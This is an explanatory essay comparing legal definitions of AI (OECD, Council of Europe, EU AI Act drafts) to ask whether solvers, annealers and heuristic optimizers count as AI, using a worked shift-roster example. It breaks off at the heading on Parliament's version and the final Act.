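# Are solvers, annealers and heuristic optimizers "AI" in law? The EU, OECD, US and Chinese definitions compared

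## Solvers, heuristics and annealers, and what a legal definition has to decide

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to software that meets their definition of AI. A chatbot plainly does, but optimization tools, an older family of programs, are harder to classify. These tools search a very large number of possible plans for one that scores well on a chosen measure. Airports use them to assign flights to gates, and hospitals use them to draw up duty rosters. Many of them do not learn from data. A person specifies the measure and the constraints, and the program looks for a plan that scores well and satisfies the constraints.

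Suppose two employers each use a program to assign shifts. One runs a neural network trained on years of past rosters. The other runs an integer-programming solver, which finds the cheapest roster and proves that no cheaper one exists. Even if both programs produce the same roster, the law may regulate only the first. The European Union's AI Act covers only what it calls an AI system, and the European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) ("the Guidelines") describe software that falls outside that term. According to Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system*, a law firm's summary, this software includes systems for improving mathematical optimization and systems based on classical heuristics.

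Whether such a line makes sense depends on what the tools do, which is easiest to see on a problem small enough to check by hand.

### The roster example

Three workers, A, B and C, have to cover an early, a late and a night shift, one shift each. Every pairing has a cost:

| Worker | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Somebody has to choose the numbers, which might stand for overtime pay, travel, or how much each worker dislikes the hours. The tool tries to make a roster's total as small as possible, and the formula for that total is called the objective function. There are six possible rosters, with totals of 15, 17, 18, 18, 20 and 22.

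An obvious way to fill the table is to repeatedly choose the lowest-cost pair still available. This first puts A on the early shift at a cost of 2, then B on the late shift at 7, and leaves C the night shift at 9, for a total of 18. The best roster puts A on late, B on early and C on night, for 3 + 3 + 9 = 15. The rule goes wrong at its first step, which saves 1 on A but adds 4 to the cost of B.

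C could correctly object that B has the lowest figure for the night shift, at 8, but sending B there and C to the early shift brings the total to 17. To explain why C works nights, one has to compare whole rosters rather than single entries in the table.

### How an exact solver finds 15 and proves it

An exact solver works on an integer program: an objective function and a set of constraints, over variables that take whole-number values. The roster needs nine variables. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if worker $i$ takes shift $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cost in the table. The problem is then

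$$\min \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1 \ \text{for each worker } i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij}=1 \ \text{for each shift } j.$$

A computer can try all six rosters, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. In *Integer programming solvers*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Vitercik (2024) estimates that a machine checking a billion settings a second would take 17 minutes to test every setting of 40 yes-or-no variables, and about 31 years for 60 variables. Branch and bound, the main algorithm inside commercial solvers, avoids most of this work by discarding whole groups of solutions at once.

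To discard a group, the solver needs a bound, a cost that no solution in the group can go below. A simple bound for the roster is the total cost of giving each worker their cheapest open shift, ignoring the constraint that each shift takes only one worker. Dropping a constraint can never raise the minimum, so this total is never higher than the lowest cost in the group.

1. The cheapest-first roster, at 18, serves as the incumbent, meaning the best solution so far. With nothing yet fixed, the bound is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, with all three workers on the early shift. The best roster therefore costs between 11 and 18.
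2. The solver branches on A. With A on early the bound is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17, with A on late it is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12, and with A on night it is 9 + 3 + 6 = 18. The night branch cannot improve on 18, so the solver drops it.
3. It explores the most promising branch, A on late, which holds two rosters. One costs 15 and the other 17. The first becomes the new incumbent.
4. The remaining branch, A on early, has a bound of 17. That is worse than 15, so the solver drops it too. Nothing is left open, and 15 is the minimum.

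Three of the six rosters never came up for inspection. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from a solver maker, defines the gap as the difference between the incumbent's cost and the best remaining bound. Here it shrinks from 7 to 6 to 0, and a gap of zero demonstrates optimality. (A commercial solver would take its bound from the linear relaxation, in which variables may take any value between 0 and 1. For a pure assignment problem like this one, the relaxation already has a whole-number solution of minimum cost, so the solver could stop at the first step. Real rosters add rest periods, qualifications and contract hours, and then the branching usually starts in earnest.)

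Any correct exact solver returns the same roster for this table, because only one roster has the lowest total, 15. When several rosters tie for the lowest total, two correct solvers can assign different people to the night shift.

### Simulated annealing

Proving that a solution is optimal can take too long to be worthwhile on large problems. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) started from the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Every exact method they knew of required effort that grew exponentially with the number of cities. They proposed simulated annealing, a metaheuristic based on the slow cooling of solids. A metaheuristic is a general-purpose procedure that looks for good solutions without proving anything about them.

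Applied to the roster, the method repeatedly picks two workers at random and considers swapping their shifts. If the swap lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged, the program makes it. If the swap raises the cost, the program makes it with probability

$$\exp(-\text{increase}/T),$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the run goes on. MIT's *Simulated Annealing* (2015), a set of course notes, gives the same formula.

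The cheapest-first roster has a cost of 18. Swapping A and B lowers the cost to 15, so the program accepts the swap at once. The next random proposal might be to swap B and C, which would raise the cost to 17. At $T=2$, the program would accept this swap with probability $\exp(-1)$, or about 0.37. To decide, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the swap if the number is no larger than that probability. The probability would be 0.82 at $T=10$ and only 0.02 at $T=0.5$.

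The search can move away from the best roster because nothing in the program marks it as the best. In a big problem, the search can easily get stuck at a roster that no single swap improves, even though a much better one is several swaps away. Occasionally accepting a swap that raises the cost can get it unstuck. The roster example is too small for the search to get stuck this way, because from each of the five inferior rosters, some swap lowers the cost.

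*Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) reviews theorems which guarantee that the method converges on the optimum if the temperature falls slowly enough. But the paper notes that the constants in these theorems are so large that the analysis cannot establish that annealing beats trying every solution. In practice, annealing at the time did better than specialized heuristics on some problems and worse on others. The paper also cites a comparison in which the choice of cooling schedule alone changed the quality of the solution by up to 10 percent. A developer who picks the cooling schedule can therefore affect who works nights, probably without thinking of it that way.

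### The form a quantum annealer takes

A quantum annealer carries out a related search in hardware. The machine starts its quantum bits in a state where every combination of 0s and 1s is equally likely, then gradually switches on an energy function that represents the problem. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the device, the bits end in the combination with the lowest energy. Real devices don't fully meet these conditions, so operators repeat the run many times and keep the best result.

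The machine needs the problem in one particular form, a quadratic unconstrained binary optimization problem, or QUBO. The word "unconstrained" causes the trouble. As *Quantum Annealing for Industry Applications* (2021) explains, users cannot impose constraints on the variables directly, so the usual approach is to make broken constraints expensive. For the roster this gives

$$E(x)=\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}x_{ij}+P\sum_i\Big(1-\sum_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+P\sum_j\Big(1-\sum_i x_{ij}\Big)^2 .$$

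The first penalty is zero only if every worker has exactly one shift, and the second is zero only if every shift has exactly one worker. *Trust Region Bayesian Optimization of Annealing Schedules on a Quantum Annealer* (2025) uses the same pair of penalties for a route problem, with cities in place of workers and positions on the tour in place of shifts. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) gives ready-made penalties for other common constraints.

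Multiplying out the squares gives the numbers the annealer receives: a weight of $c_{ij}-2P$ on each of the nine variables, a coupling of $2P$ between any two variables that share a worker or a shift (eighteen pairs), and a constant of $6P$.

Somebody still has to choose $P$, and if it is too low, an invalid setting gets the lowest score. Nine binary variables have 512 settings, of which only six are valid rosters. With $P=4$, the lowest score is 14, from a setting that puts A on late and B on early but leaves C at home and the night shift empty. Leaving out C's shift takes 9 off the score and adds only two penalties of 4. Once $P$ exceeds 4.5, the best valid roster has the lowest score. At $P=10$, every valid roster scores 22 or less and every invalid setting scores at least 26.

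In theory the penalty could be infinite, but *Flight Gate Assignment with a Quantum Annealer* (2018) notes that this is impossible in practice and that the weights must be chosen carefully. *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science* (2026) derives tight conditions on $P$ under which the penalized problem is equivalent to the original.

### Six versions of one tool

The legal definitions in later sections all face the same six versions of the roster example.

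| Version | Who or what fixes the rule | Who or what fixes the costs | Who or what fixes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: hand-written rule (cheapest free pair first) | A programmer, step by step | The employer | The rule itself, which gives 18 |
| S: exact solver | The solver's developers write the search; the employer's modeler writes the constraints | The employer | The minimum of the objective function, 15, with proof |
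| H: simulated annealing | A developer, who picks the moves and the cooling schedule | The employer | A random search that will usually reach 15, without proof |
| Q: quantum annealer | A developer, who picks the formula and the penalty $P$ | The employer | A physical process and repeated readings, without proof |
| L: solver fed with learned cost predictions | As in S | A model trained on past data | The minimum for the predicted costs |
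| N: model trained end to end | Training on past rosters | Nobody states them; the training data reflect past choices | The trained model, which may break a constraint unless other code checks |

People wrote every line of both R and S. R's programmer spelled out how to choose at each step, and R never compares one complete roster with another, whereas the modeler behind S specified only what makes a roster valid and what makes it cheap. Much of the legal argument is about whether that difference amounts to inference.

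Version L is awkward in another way. Its solver is the same as the one in S, so a person who looked only at the solver would find nothing learned in it. If the learned model happened to predict the nine costs in the table, the output would be the same too.

The more exotic versions have counterparts on the market. AWV-Informationen's *KI ist mehr als nur Machine Learning* (2022), an article by Stephanie Strobel of the Munich rostering firm Planerio, recommends building duty rosters with genetic algorithms, metaheuristics that keep a population of candidate solutions, recombine the best ones and alter them at random. Strobel also describes learned models that feed predictions to an optimizer, and reports that Planerio and a university laboratory had solved their first rosters on quantum computers. The quantum hardware should not decide the legal question by itself, since the European Commission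 treats quantum computers as machine-based systems like any others.

Strobel's title translates as "AI is more than just machine learning". A vendor has commercial reasons to take that view, but many AI researchers share it.

### Why one field calls this AI and another does not

*Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, now in its fourth edition, covers search, local search and optimization, and constraint satisfaction in Part II, on problem-solving, and reaches machine learning only in Part V. A later chapter on planning has a section on time, schedules and resources. One heading in the constraint chapter is "Constraint Propagation: Inference in CSPs" (constraint satisfaction problems). So "inference" has a technical meaning that covers some of what solvers do and doesn't require a trained model.

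University courses follow the same pattern. UC Irvine's *Local Search* teaches simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and even linear programming as AI, and Mausam's *Local Search and Optimization* (2012) lists a form of branch and bound. John McCarthy, who helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its symbolic start, also defined AI broadly. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) names search, inference, planning, heuristics and genetic programming among its branches.

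Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, has different origins. It grew out of military planning in the Second World War, and George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programming dates from 1947, nine years before the Dartmouth workshop. Wiberg, Dai and colleagues surveyed Fellows of INFORMS, the field's main professional society, in 2024 and reported the results in *Synergizing Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2026). Of the 39 Fellows whose views on the relationship they report, 27 called AI and operations research adjacent disciplines, nine called AI a subset of operations research, and three called operations research a subset of AI. The sample is small, and these senior members are unlikely to be neutral about their own field.

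The gap between AI and operations research is partly one of vocabulary. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues, 2025) describes two communities that share techniques but lack a common language, with AI relying more on data and operations research on explicit models. *Does A.I. include constraint solvers?* (2017), from the solver project OptaPlanner, places constraint solvers historically in operations research but adds that this does not exclude them from other fields. Experts have no settled boundary that legislators could adopt.

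### Three ways to draft a definition

A legal definition can **list the techniques** that count as AI, and a lawyer then checks whether a solver's method is on the list. If the list covers only machine learning, N qualifies, S, H and Q do not, and L qualifies only because of its predictions. If the list also includes "search and optimization methods", as the European Commission's 2021 proposal did, all five qualify. R might as well, if picking the cheapest free pair counts as optimization. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the proposal would classify almost all software as AI. A data scientist's blog post, Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), welcomed the breadth because firms that sell an optimizer as "AI" could otherwise have avoided the regulation.

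A definition by capability describes what a system can do and leaves the method open. The key test in the EU AI Act's final definition, which ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) quotes, is whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Whether a solver passes depends on what "infers" means. Branch and bound works out a roster from a table of costs, but in a weaker sense the statistical software R also works out its outputs from its inputs.

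Some drafters define AI by comparison with human abilities. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, contrasts these definitions with ones based on specific technical competencies, and uses the word "capability" only for the technical kind. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that AI researchers favor definitions based on technical functionality, while policy-makers prefer comparisons with human thinking and behavior. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 uses both approaches, with "human-like" planning in one clause and systems "designed to act rationally" in another. A ward manager who writes rosters with a pencil is planning, so the human comparison could cover every version, R included. It could also exclude most of them if a court took "human-like" to describe how the program works rather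 than the job it does.

The third approach defines a system **by function or effect**, based on what people use its output for. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach in the United States to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that defined an "automated decision system" through its impact on decisions. Applying such a definition to the roster means finding out whether the program decides who works nights, how far a manager can or does depart from its output, and how much the result affects the worker. The algorithm inside hardly matters, so if the employer uses all six versions in the same way, the definition covers either all of them or none.

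Effect-based definitions have lasted because they don't depend on method. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, drafters began revising capability definitions to make sure they covered the new systems, but effect-based definitions, as Adams and colleagues observe, needed no update. Effect-based definitions also cover old methods when they cause harm. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the algorithm that British regulators used in 2020 to derive school grades after exams were cancelled. It relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the outcry led senior officials to resign.

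A definition based on a system's effects is hard to limit. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017, and a city agency argued at a hearing that the working definition might include formulas in a spreadsheet. The task force spent much of its eighteen months on the definition. Drafters can narrow the scope by listing the decisions that count, such as hiring or the allocation of work, and many laws combine such a list with a technical definition. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) gives a reason for combining them: not every system with a given capability poses a risk that needs regulating. But a tool must then pass both tests, so a night-shift worker can be left outside the law's protection if the exact solver that plainly decides who works nights fails the technical one.

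## The OECD definition and what it leaves to interpretation

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most regulatory and standards definitions in this area derive from the work of the 38-member Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD Council adopted a definition of an "AI system" in May 2019, as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, and revised it in November 2023.

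| Element | 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "can [...] make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
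| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

In a post on the update, the OECD gives a reason for each change. Objectives can be implicit because a program may follow rules without representing their purpose, as when a self-driving car obeys traffic rules that protect lives. A system can also learn objectives in training, as ChatGPT partly did by imitating human text. The OECD added "content" to make clear that generative systems count, although text and images were technically already a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. Adaptiveness refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as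 a speech recognizer that adjusts to its user's voice. The definition describes a range of adaptiveness and sets no minimum, so a tool that never changes can still qualify.

The 2023 change that matters for a scheduling tool is the verb "infers". The OECD says this edit was meant to underscore the role of input, which people or machines may provide. It does not list keeping simple software out among its reasons for the 2023 edits, but the verb still changes the test. Version R, the hand-written rule, easily meets the 2019 definition because it makes a decision for an objective that a person set. Under the 2023 definition, someone has to determine whether it infers anything.

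### Models, inference and the two phases

The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum to clarify the new wording. A companion post, the OECD's *What is AI?*, summarizes the memorandum's main points and quotes several passages from it.

The memorandum divides the life of a system into a build phase and a use phase. In the build phase, people or machines produce one or more models. In the use phase, the system uses these models to generate an output from new input. A model is "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences", and people may develop it by hand. Inference generally means the step from input to output, typically after deployment. But the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" is to be read "as also referring to the build phase", where a model is derived from inputs or data.

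The idea that a person can write the model predates the memorandum. Sun and colleagues trace it to the expert group that drew on Russell and Norvig's textbook for its conceptual scheme when preparing the 2019 Recommendation. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it, and an "agent function" that maps what the agent has perceived to an action. The expert group renamed this function "operational logic". Under the group's longer definition, an AI system abstracts its perceptions into models "manually or automatically" and then interprets them, which means "deriving an outcome from a model". Version S fits this definition closely because the employer's modeler turns the ward into an integer program by hand and the solver derives a roster from it. The Council adopted a shorter text without this passage, so the passage is evidence only of what the experts had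 in mind.

The word "model" has become vaguer since 2019, when it meant a representation of the system's environment. Sun and colleagues find several conflicting senses in the 2024 memorandum, including a representation, a component that makes inferences, and any of "various kinds of input-output functions". The integer program behind S is a model in all three senses. R turns a table of costs into a roster, so it is an input-output function, but it does not obviously represent anything. Whether R contains a model therefore depends on which sentence of the memorandum one applies.

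### Symbolic methods, human-written rules and search

The OECD definition doesn't require machine learning. The OECD also names knowledge-based approaches, and explains that symbolic systems rely on "explicit descriptions of variables and of their interrelations". People may write these descriptions. The OECD's example is a system that reasons about manufacturing, with variables for factories, goods, workers and vehicles. The roster's integer program has fairly similar variables for workers and shifts.

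Human-written rules appear in the memorandum's discussion of objectives. One category is objectives that are "implicit in rules and policies", and the example is a driving system with the rule of stopping at a red light. R works in a similar way. Its rule tells it what to do next, and the aim of a cheap roster exists only in the programmer's mind. (A driving system presumably does a good deal more than obey one rule, so the example doesn't prove that a single rule is enough.)

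The same discussion also covers optimization. Developers encode some objectives explicitly, for instance "through an objective function". The examples of systems with such objectives include "combinatorial problem-solving systems, planning algorithms, and dynamic programming algorithms". A combinatorial problem involves finding the best choice among a finite set of combinations, such as the best of six rosters. The description fits S (the exact solver), H (simulated annealing) and Q (the quantum annealer). Because the list appears in an account of the objectives of AI systems, it would be odd for its examples not to be AI systems, even though its purpose may be to illustrate kinds of objective rather than to settle which programs are AI.

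### The roster example, element by element

| Element of the 2023 definition | R: hand-written rule | S, H and Q: solver and annealers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Implicit in the rule | Explicit: total cost, plus penalties in Q |
| Input | The cost table | The cost table and constraints, which Q receives as weights and couplings |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Unclear | Probably |
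| Output | A roster | A roster |
| Can influence an environment | Yes: C works nights | Yes: C works nights, if the tool finds the best roster |
| Autonomy | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | None, and none required | None, and none required |

The roster counts as a decision if the employer applies it automatically and as a recommendation if a manager has to approve it, and either satisfies the definition. The expert group's 2019 account made this less obvious because it described an AI system as consisting of sensors, operational logic and actuators. Sun and colleagues point out that credit-scoring software has no actuator of its own. However, the group's diagram allowed human actuators, so a ward manager who posts the roster would be part of the system.

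Autonomy also depends mostly on how the employer sets up the system. The OECD's 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* distinguishes four levels, which PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* summarizes. The system only recommends, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person intervenes, or acts entirely alone. An employer could run the same solver at any of these levels without changing its code.

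### Does a solver infer?

The remaining element of the definition is the verb "infers". Under the OECD's explanation, a system infers how to generate outputs when it receives input from its environment and runs it through models and algorithms to compute an output. S takes in the cost table, applies the integer program and computes a roster by branch and bound. This is calculation, but so is the OECD's own example of inference, in which a neural network classifies an image by passing the pixels through a long algebraic expression of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations.

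The OECD's discussion of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, offers a second argument. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules, which were enough for legal moves but not for good ones. The good moves came largely from its ability "to reason about future trajectories in the game". Similarly, the constraints in S determine only which rosters are valid. Any of the three workers could take the night shift without breaking them, and C gets it because the search compared the alternatives. According to its disclaimer, the post gives its authors' opinions and not necessarily the OECD's official views, so the comparison is informative but not authoritative.

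The opposing argument relies on the definition's exact wording, which requires a system to infer *how to generate* outputs, not just the outputs themselves. S works out who should work nights, but its developers decided how it would do so when they wrote the search. A trained model is different because training produced its procedure. The memorandum's reference to the build phase seems to be about this. Also, if running input through an algorithm were enough to count as inferring, a spreadsheet that adds up overtime would infer too, and the word would exclude almost nothing.

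The narrow reading, however, would exclude every knowledge-based system that people build by hand, because it requires a system to derive its own model from data. The OECD plainly means to include those systems. In the memorandum, the phrase refers "also" to the build phase, so inference can happen in that phase but isn't limited to it. The OECD's own texts therefore better support the view that S infers.

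The definition should treat H and Q the same way as S. H's simulated annealing also computes its roster from the cost table, and the definition doesn't require proof that the result is the best. In Q, a physical process does the searching, so the phrase "processing the input through algorithms" fits slightly awkwardly. But that process runs on a formula that represents the roster problem, and the definition doesn't depend on what kind of machine does the work.

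The worry about breadth applies much more strongly to R, which follows fixed steps and never compares whole rosters. But R does compute an output from an input, and the OECD describes the definition as covering systems "ranging from simple to complex". The OECD acknowledges in the same post that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. It adds that people tend no longer to consider optical character recognition AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods. Nothing in this material clearly establishes whether R is AI.

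### A definition without legal force, and its copies

None of this obliges an employer to do anything. The OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding". They express a political commitment by governments, which are expected to do their best to carry them out, and the definition applies only "for the purpose of this Recommendation". The OECD adds that countries remain free to make their own regulatory choices and may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular use. A vague boundary does little harm in such a document, but Sun and colleagues argue that it matters more once a binding law uses the same wording.

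Many documents have borrowed the OECD's definitions. The EU AI Act adapts the 2023 wording, and a US federal statute has a definition close to the 2019 one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted the 2019 text for its voluntary framework on AI risk. The OECD also shaped its 2023 revision partly to align with the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating.

The closest copy of the OECD definition is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organization separate from the EU. The treaty repeats the 2023 text almost word for word, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". It binds states rather than companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but have more freedom in how they address risks from other private actors. The 2025 commentary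 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signatures by eleven member states, the EU and five other countries, but no ratifications at that time.

The Council of Europe's definition uses nearly the same words as the OECD's, but its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) suggests a different reading. The report contrasts AI systems with "simpler traditional software systems based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". That almost certainly excludes R. Read literally, it could also exclude S, since people wrote the constraints, the costs and the search. But the report describes the simpler software as using such rules "to automatically execute operations", which fits R's fixed steps better than a search through alternatives. The report also refers readers to the OECD memorandum for detail, which includes combinatorial problem-solving and the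 red-light rule.

The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so states have to settle the matter themselves. They may specify the definition further in domestic law, "without limiting its scope". A state could therefore classify exact solvers as AI systems, but it could exclude them only if the treaty's definition does not already cover them, which is the question in dispute.

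### OECD work in 2025 and 2026

The November 2023 wording still stands. Ministers revised other parts of the Recommendation in May 2024, and the OECD's digital policy committee must report on its continued relevance within five years of that revision, so by 2029. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) reports that at a February 2025 event, Karine Perset, then acting head of the OECD's AI division, called for further refinement of the definition. Her stated concern was AI's ethical and societal impact, not the status of older software.

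The OECD has since reused the definition unchanged. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it issued guidance for companies on responsible AI on 19 February 2026. In the glossary, the OECD keeps the 2023 wording and observes that the EU, the Council of Europe and others adopt it, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. Even a slight departure could change whether a solver or a hand-written rule counts as AI.

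The working paper on AI agents, published six days earlier, compares 18 sources with the elements of the definition. According to PPC Land, all 18 mention objectives and outputs, only four mention data or input, and inference is often implicit. The paper also describes inference in newer systems as extended deliberation while the system runs. This process resembles branch and bound more closely than a single pass through a neural network does. But the description concerns groups of cooperating AI agents, so it only indirectly supports the view that a solver infers.

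## How search and optimization entered and left the text of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act now defines an AI system in words close to the OECD's, but the original proposal used a list of techniques that included "search and optimization methods". The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published that proposal in April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate (a different body from the Council of Europe), and the elected European Parliament then amended it separately before agreeing on a common text. The Council's version of December 2022 kept the phrase. Parliament's version of June 2023 and the final Act of 2024 omit it, which raises the question of whether legislators also excluded these methods from the definition.

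### The list of April 2021

Under Article 3(1) of the proposal, software counted as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I and it could generate outputs, such as decisions, for objectives that people had set. Annex I listed machine learning in point (a) and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in point (b), such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Point (c), the last, listed "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

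This list covers five versions of the roster example and probably R too, because repeatedly taking the cheapest free pair is a greedy algorithm, a standard heuristic.

Most of the proposal's duties applied only to high-risk systems. Annex III listed the uses that made a system high-risk, including "task allocation" at work, assigning people to schools and dispatching emergency services. Organizations often use optimization tools for such jobs, so an employer's exact solver could well have been a high-risk system. Some of the duties would have suited a solver. For example, the provider had to document what the system was "designed to optimise for", which in S is the objective function. A separate paragraph covered data governance for high-risk systems that involve no training of models, so the Commission clearly expected some to exist.

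### What governments wrote about point (c)

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments that 17 governments submitted in autumn 2021, contains many complaints that the definition was too broad. Austria thought it would classify almost any modern software as AI, and Estonia thought it included much that is "just IT". Portugal called the definition "absurdly vague" and circular, because it defined AI by a list of "artificial intelligence techniques" that included practically all of computing. Denmark and Sweden objected to points (b) and (c) together. France suggested that legislators could delete point (b).

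In the comment most relevant to solvers, Slovakia asked for a practical example of a "true AI system" that relied only on techniques in point (c), and doubted that one existed. S would be a candidate, but AI textbooks and operations researchers disagree about whether systems like it are AI.

Governments that gave examples of what the definition should exclude mostly named statistical methods. Belgium noted that randomized controlled trials are a statistical approach. Poland wanted to exclude statistical techniques, the Czech Republic mentioned linear regression, and Denmark objected to including common statistical systems that had been around for decades. No government singled out search or optimization as the problem in the published comments on the definition, although the Council withheld parts of the table.

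In its comments, Czechia proposed a definition by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had advised the Commission. That definition treats scheduling, search and optimization as kinds of "machine reasoning". But Czechia also asked legislators to exclude "simple" systems that run fixed algorithms determined by humans, a description that fits the code of S rather well. A year later the Czech government was leading the Council's negotiations, and the text it produced contains the same tension.

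Two other governments proposed their own tests. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland worried that the definition would capture ordinary automated processes and wanted it to treat "task-oriented knowledge and trained models" as fundamental to AI. S has no trained model, so it would qualify only if its constraints and costs counted as task-oriented knowledge. In a separate document titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Italy proposed limiting AI to software "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms". Italy didn't explain "self-running algorithms", which could describe nearly any program.

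Denmark and the Czech Republic also objected to defining AI in an annex. The proposal allowed the Commission to update Annex I through delegated acts, which don't go through the full legislative procedure. The EU treaties permit this only for non-essential parts of a law, and Denmark asked for an opinion from the Council's lawyers on whether the definition of AI could count as non-essential. This objection was unrelated to solvers and gave governments a reason to delete the annex whatever they thought of its contents.

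### "Learning, reasoning or modelling"

Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, produced the first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. It defined an AI system as one that receives data and inputs, infers how to achieve human-defined objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling", and generates outputs that influence its environment. The presidency explained that the change was partly meant to exclude traditional software that people don't normally consider AI. The text left point (c) of Annex I unchanged. A system still had to use a technique from the annex, and now had to use it to infer how to achieve its objectives.

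R would have had difficulty meeting the new test, because its programmer had already worked out how to seek a cheap roster. S fits the test much better, and better than it fits the final Act's definition. The 2024 wording, like the OECD's, requires a system to infer how to *generate outputs*, so one can object that the developers settled this in advance. The 2021 wording required it to infer how to *achieve objectives*. The objective of S is the lowest total cost, and nobody specified which roster achieves it. The same argument applies to H and Q.

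The phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" may come from Annex I. Spain's comments a few weeks earlier had described the annex's three points as "Learning, Reasoning and Modelling" and asked for a fourth on interaction between systems, with techniques such as game theory and negotiation. If the presidency borrowed these labels, "modelling" referred to point (c), which included optimization. This is only a guess because the presidency didn't give a source for the phrase, but the words and their order match. The origin matters because the phrase remains in Recital 12 of the final Act.

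The compromise also narrowed one of the listed high-risk uses, from "task allocation" to task allocation "based on individual behavior or personal traits or characteristics". A roster built from each worker's record of absences would probably still be covered, but one built from standard overtime rates might not be, even if the solver is AI. For makers of rostering tools, this edit may matter as much as anything in the definition. The final Act keeps the limit but also covers decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships", which could bring some of the excluded rosters back in.

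### The Council's position of December 2022

On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted the Czech presidency's final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as the Council's negotiating position. According to the accompanying note, the text narrows the definition to systems developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from "more classical software systems". The text also removes Annex I and the Commission's power to amend it by delegated act. The Commission could instead specify and update techniques within the two families through implementing acts, which give member states more control.

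The contents of point (c) moved into the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and help readers interpret them but are not binding. Bayesian estimation and statistical techniques for learning and inference went into Recital 6a, on machine learning. Search and optimization methods went into both Recital 6a and Recital 6b, which covers logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

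The two mentions of search and optimization can be read differently. Recital 6a lists them among the methods that machine learning uses. It also describes learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model", so training a neural network is an optimization problem. The mention of search and optimization there doesn't cover S, which learns nothing from data.

Recital 6b lists search and optimization, separately from expert systems, as an example of a logic- and knowledge-based approach. S also fits the recital's general description fairly well. In that description, human experts usually encode the relevant entities and relationships, as the modeler does with workers, shifts and the rule of one shift each. An engine then extracts new information through operations such as "searching". The match isn't perfect, because the recital mentions rules, ontologies and knowledge graphs rather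 than equations. H and Q fit mainly because the recital names their methods.

One sentence in Recital 6 is difficult to interpret. It excludes from AI any system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This removes R and, read literally, might also remove S. The Council of Europe's explanatory report later used nearly the same words and raises the same problem. But people also write the rules of expert systems, which Recital 6b expressly includes, so excluding every program whose contents come from people would leave little of Recital 6b. The sentence makes more sense as a version of the recital Denmark requested in 2021 to exclude "codified rules" with defined inputs and outputs. On that reading, the Council's position treated S, H and Q as AI and left R out.

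### Parliament's version and the final Act

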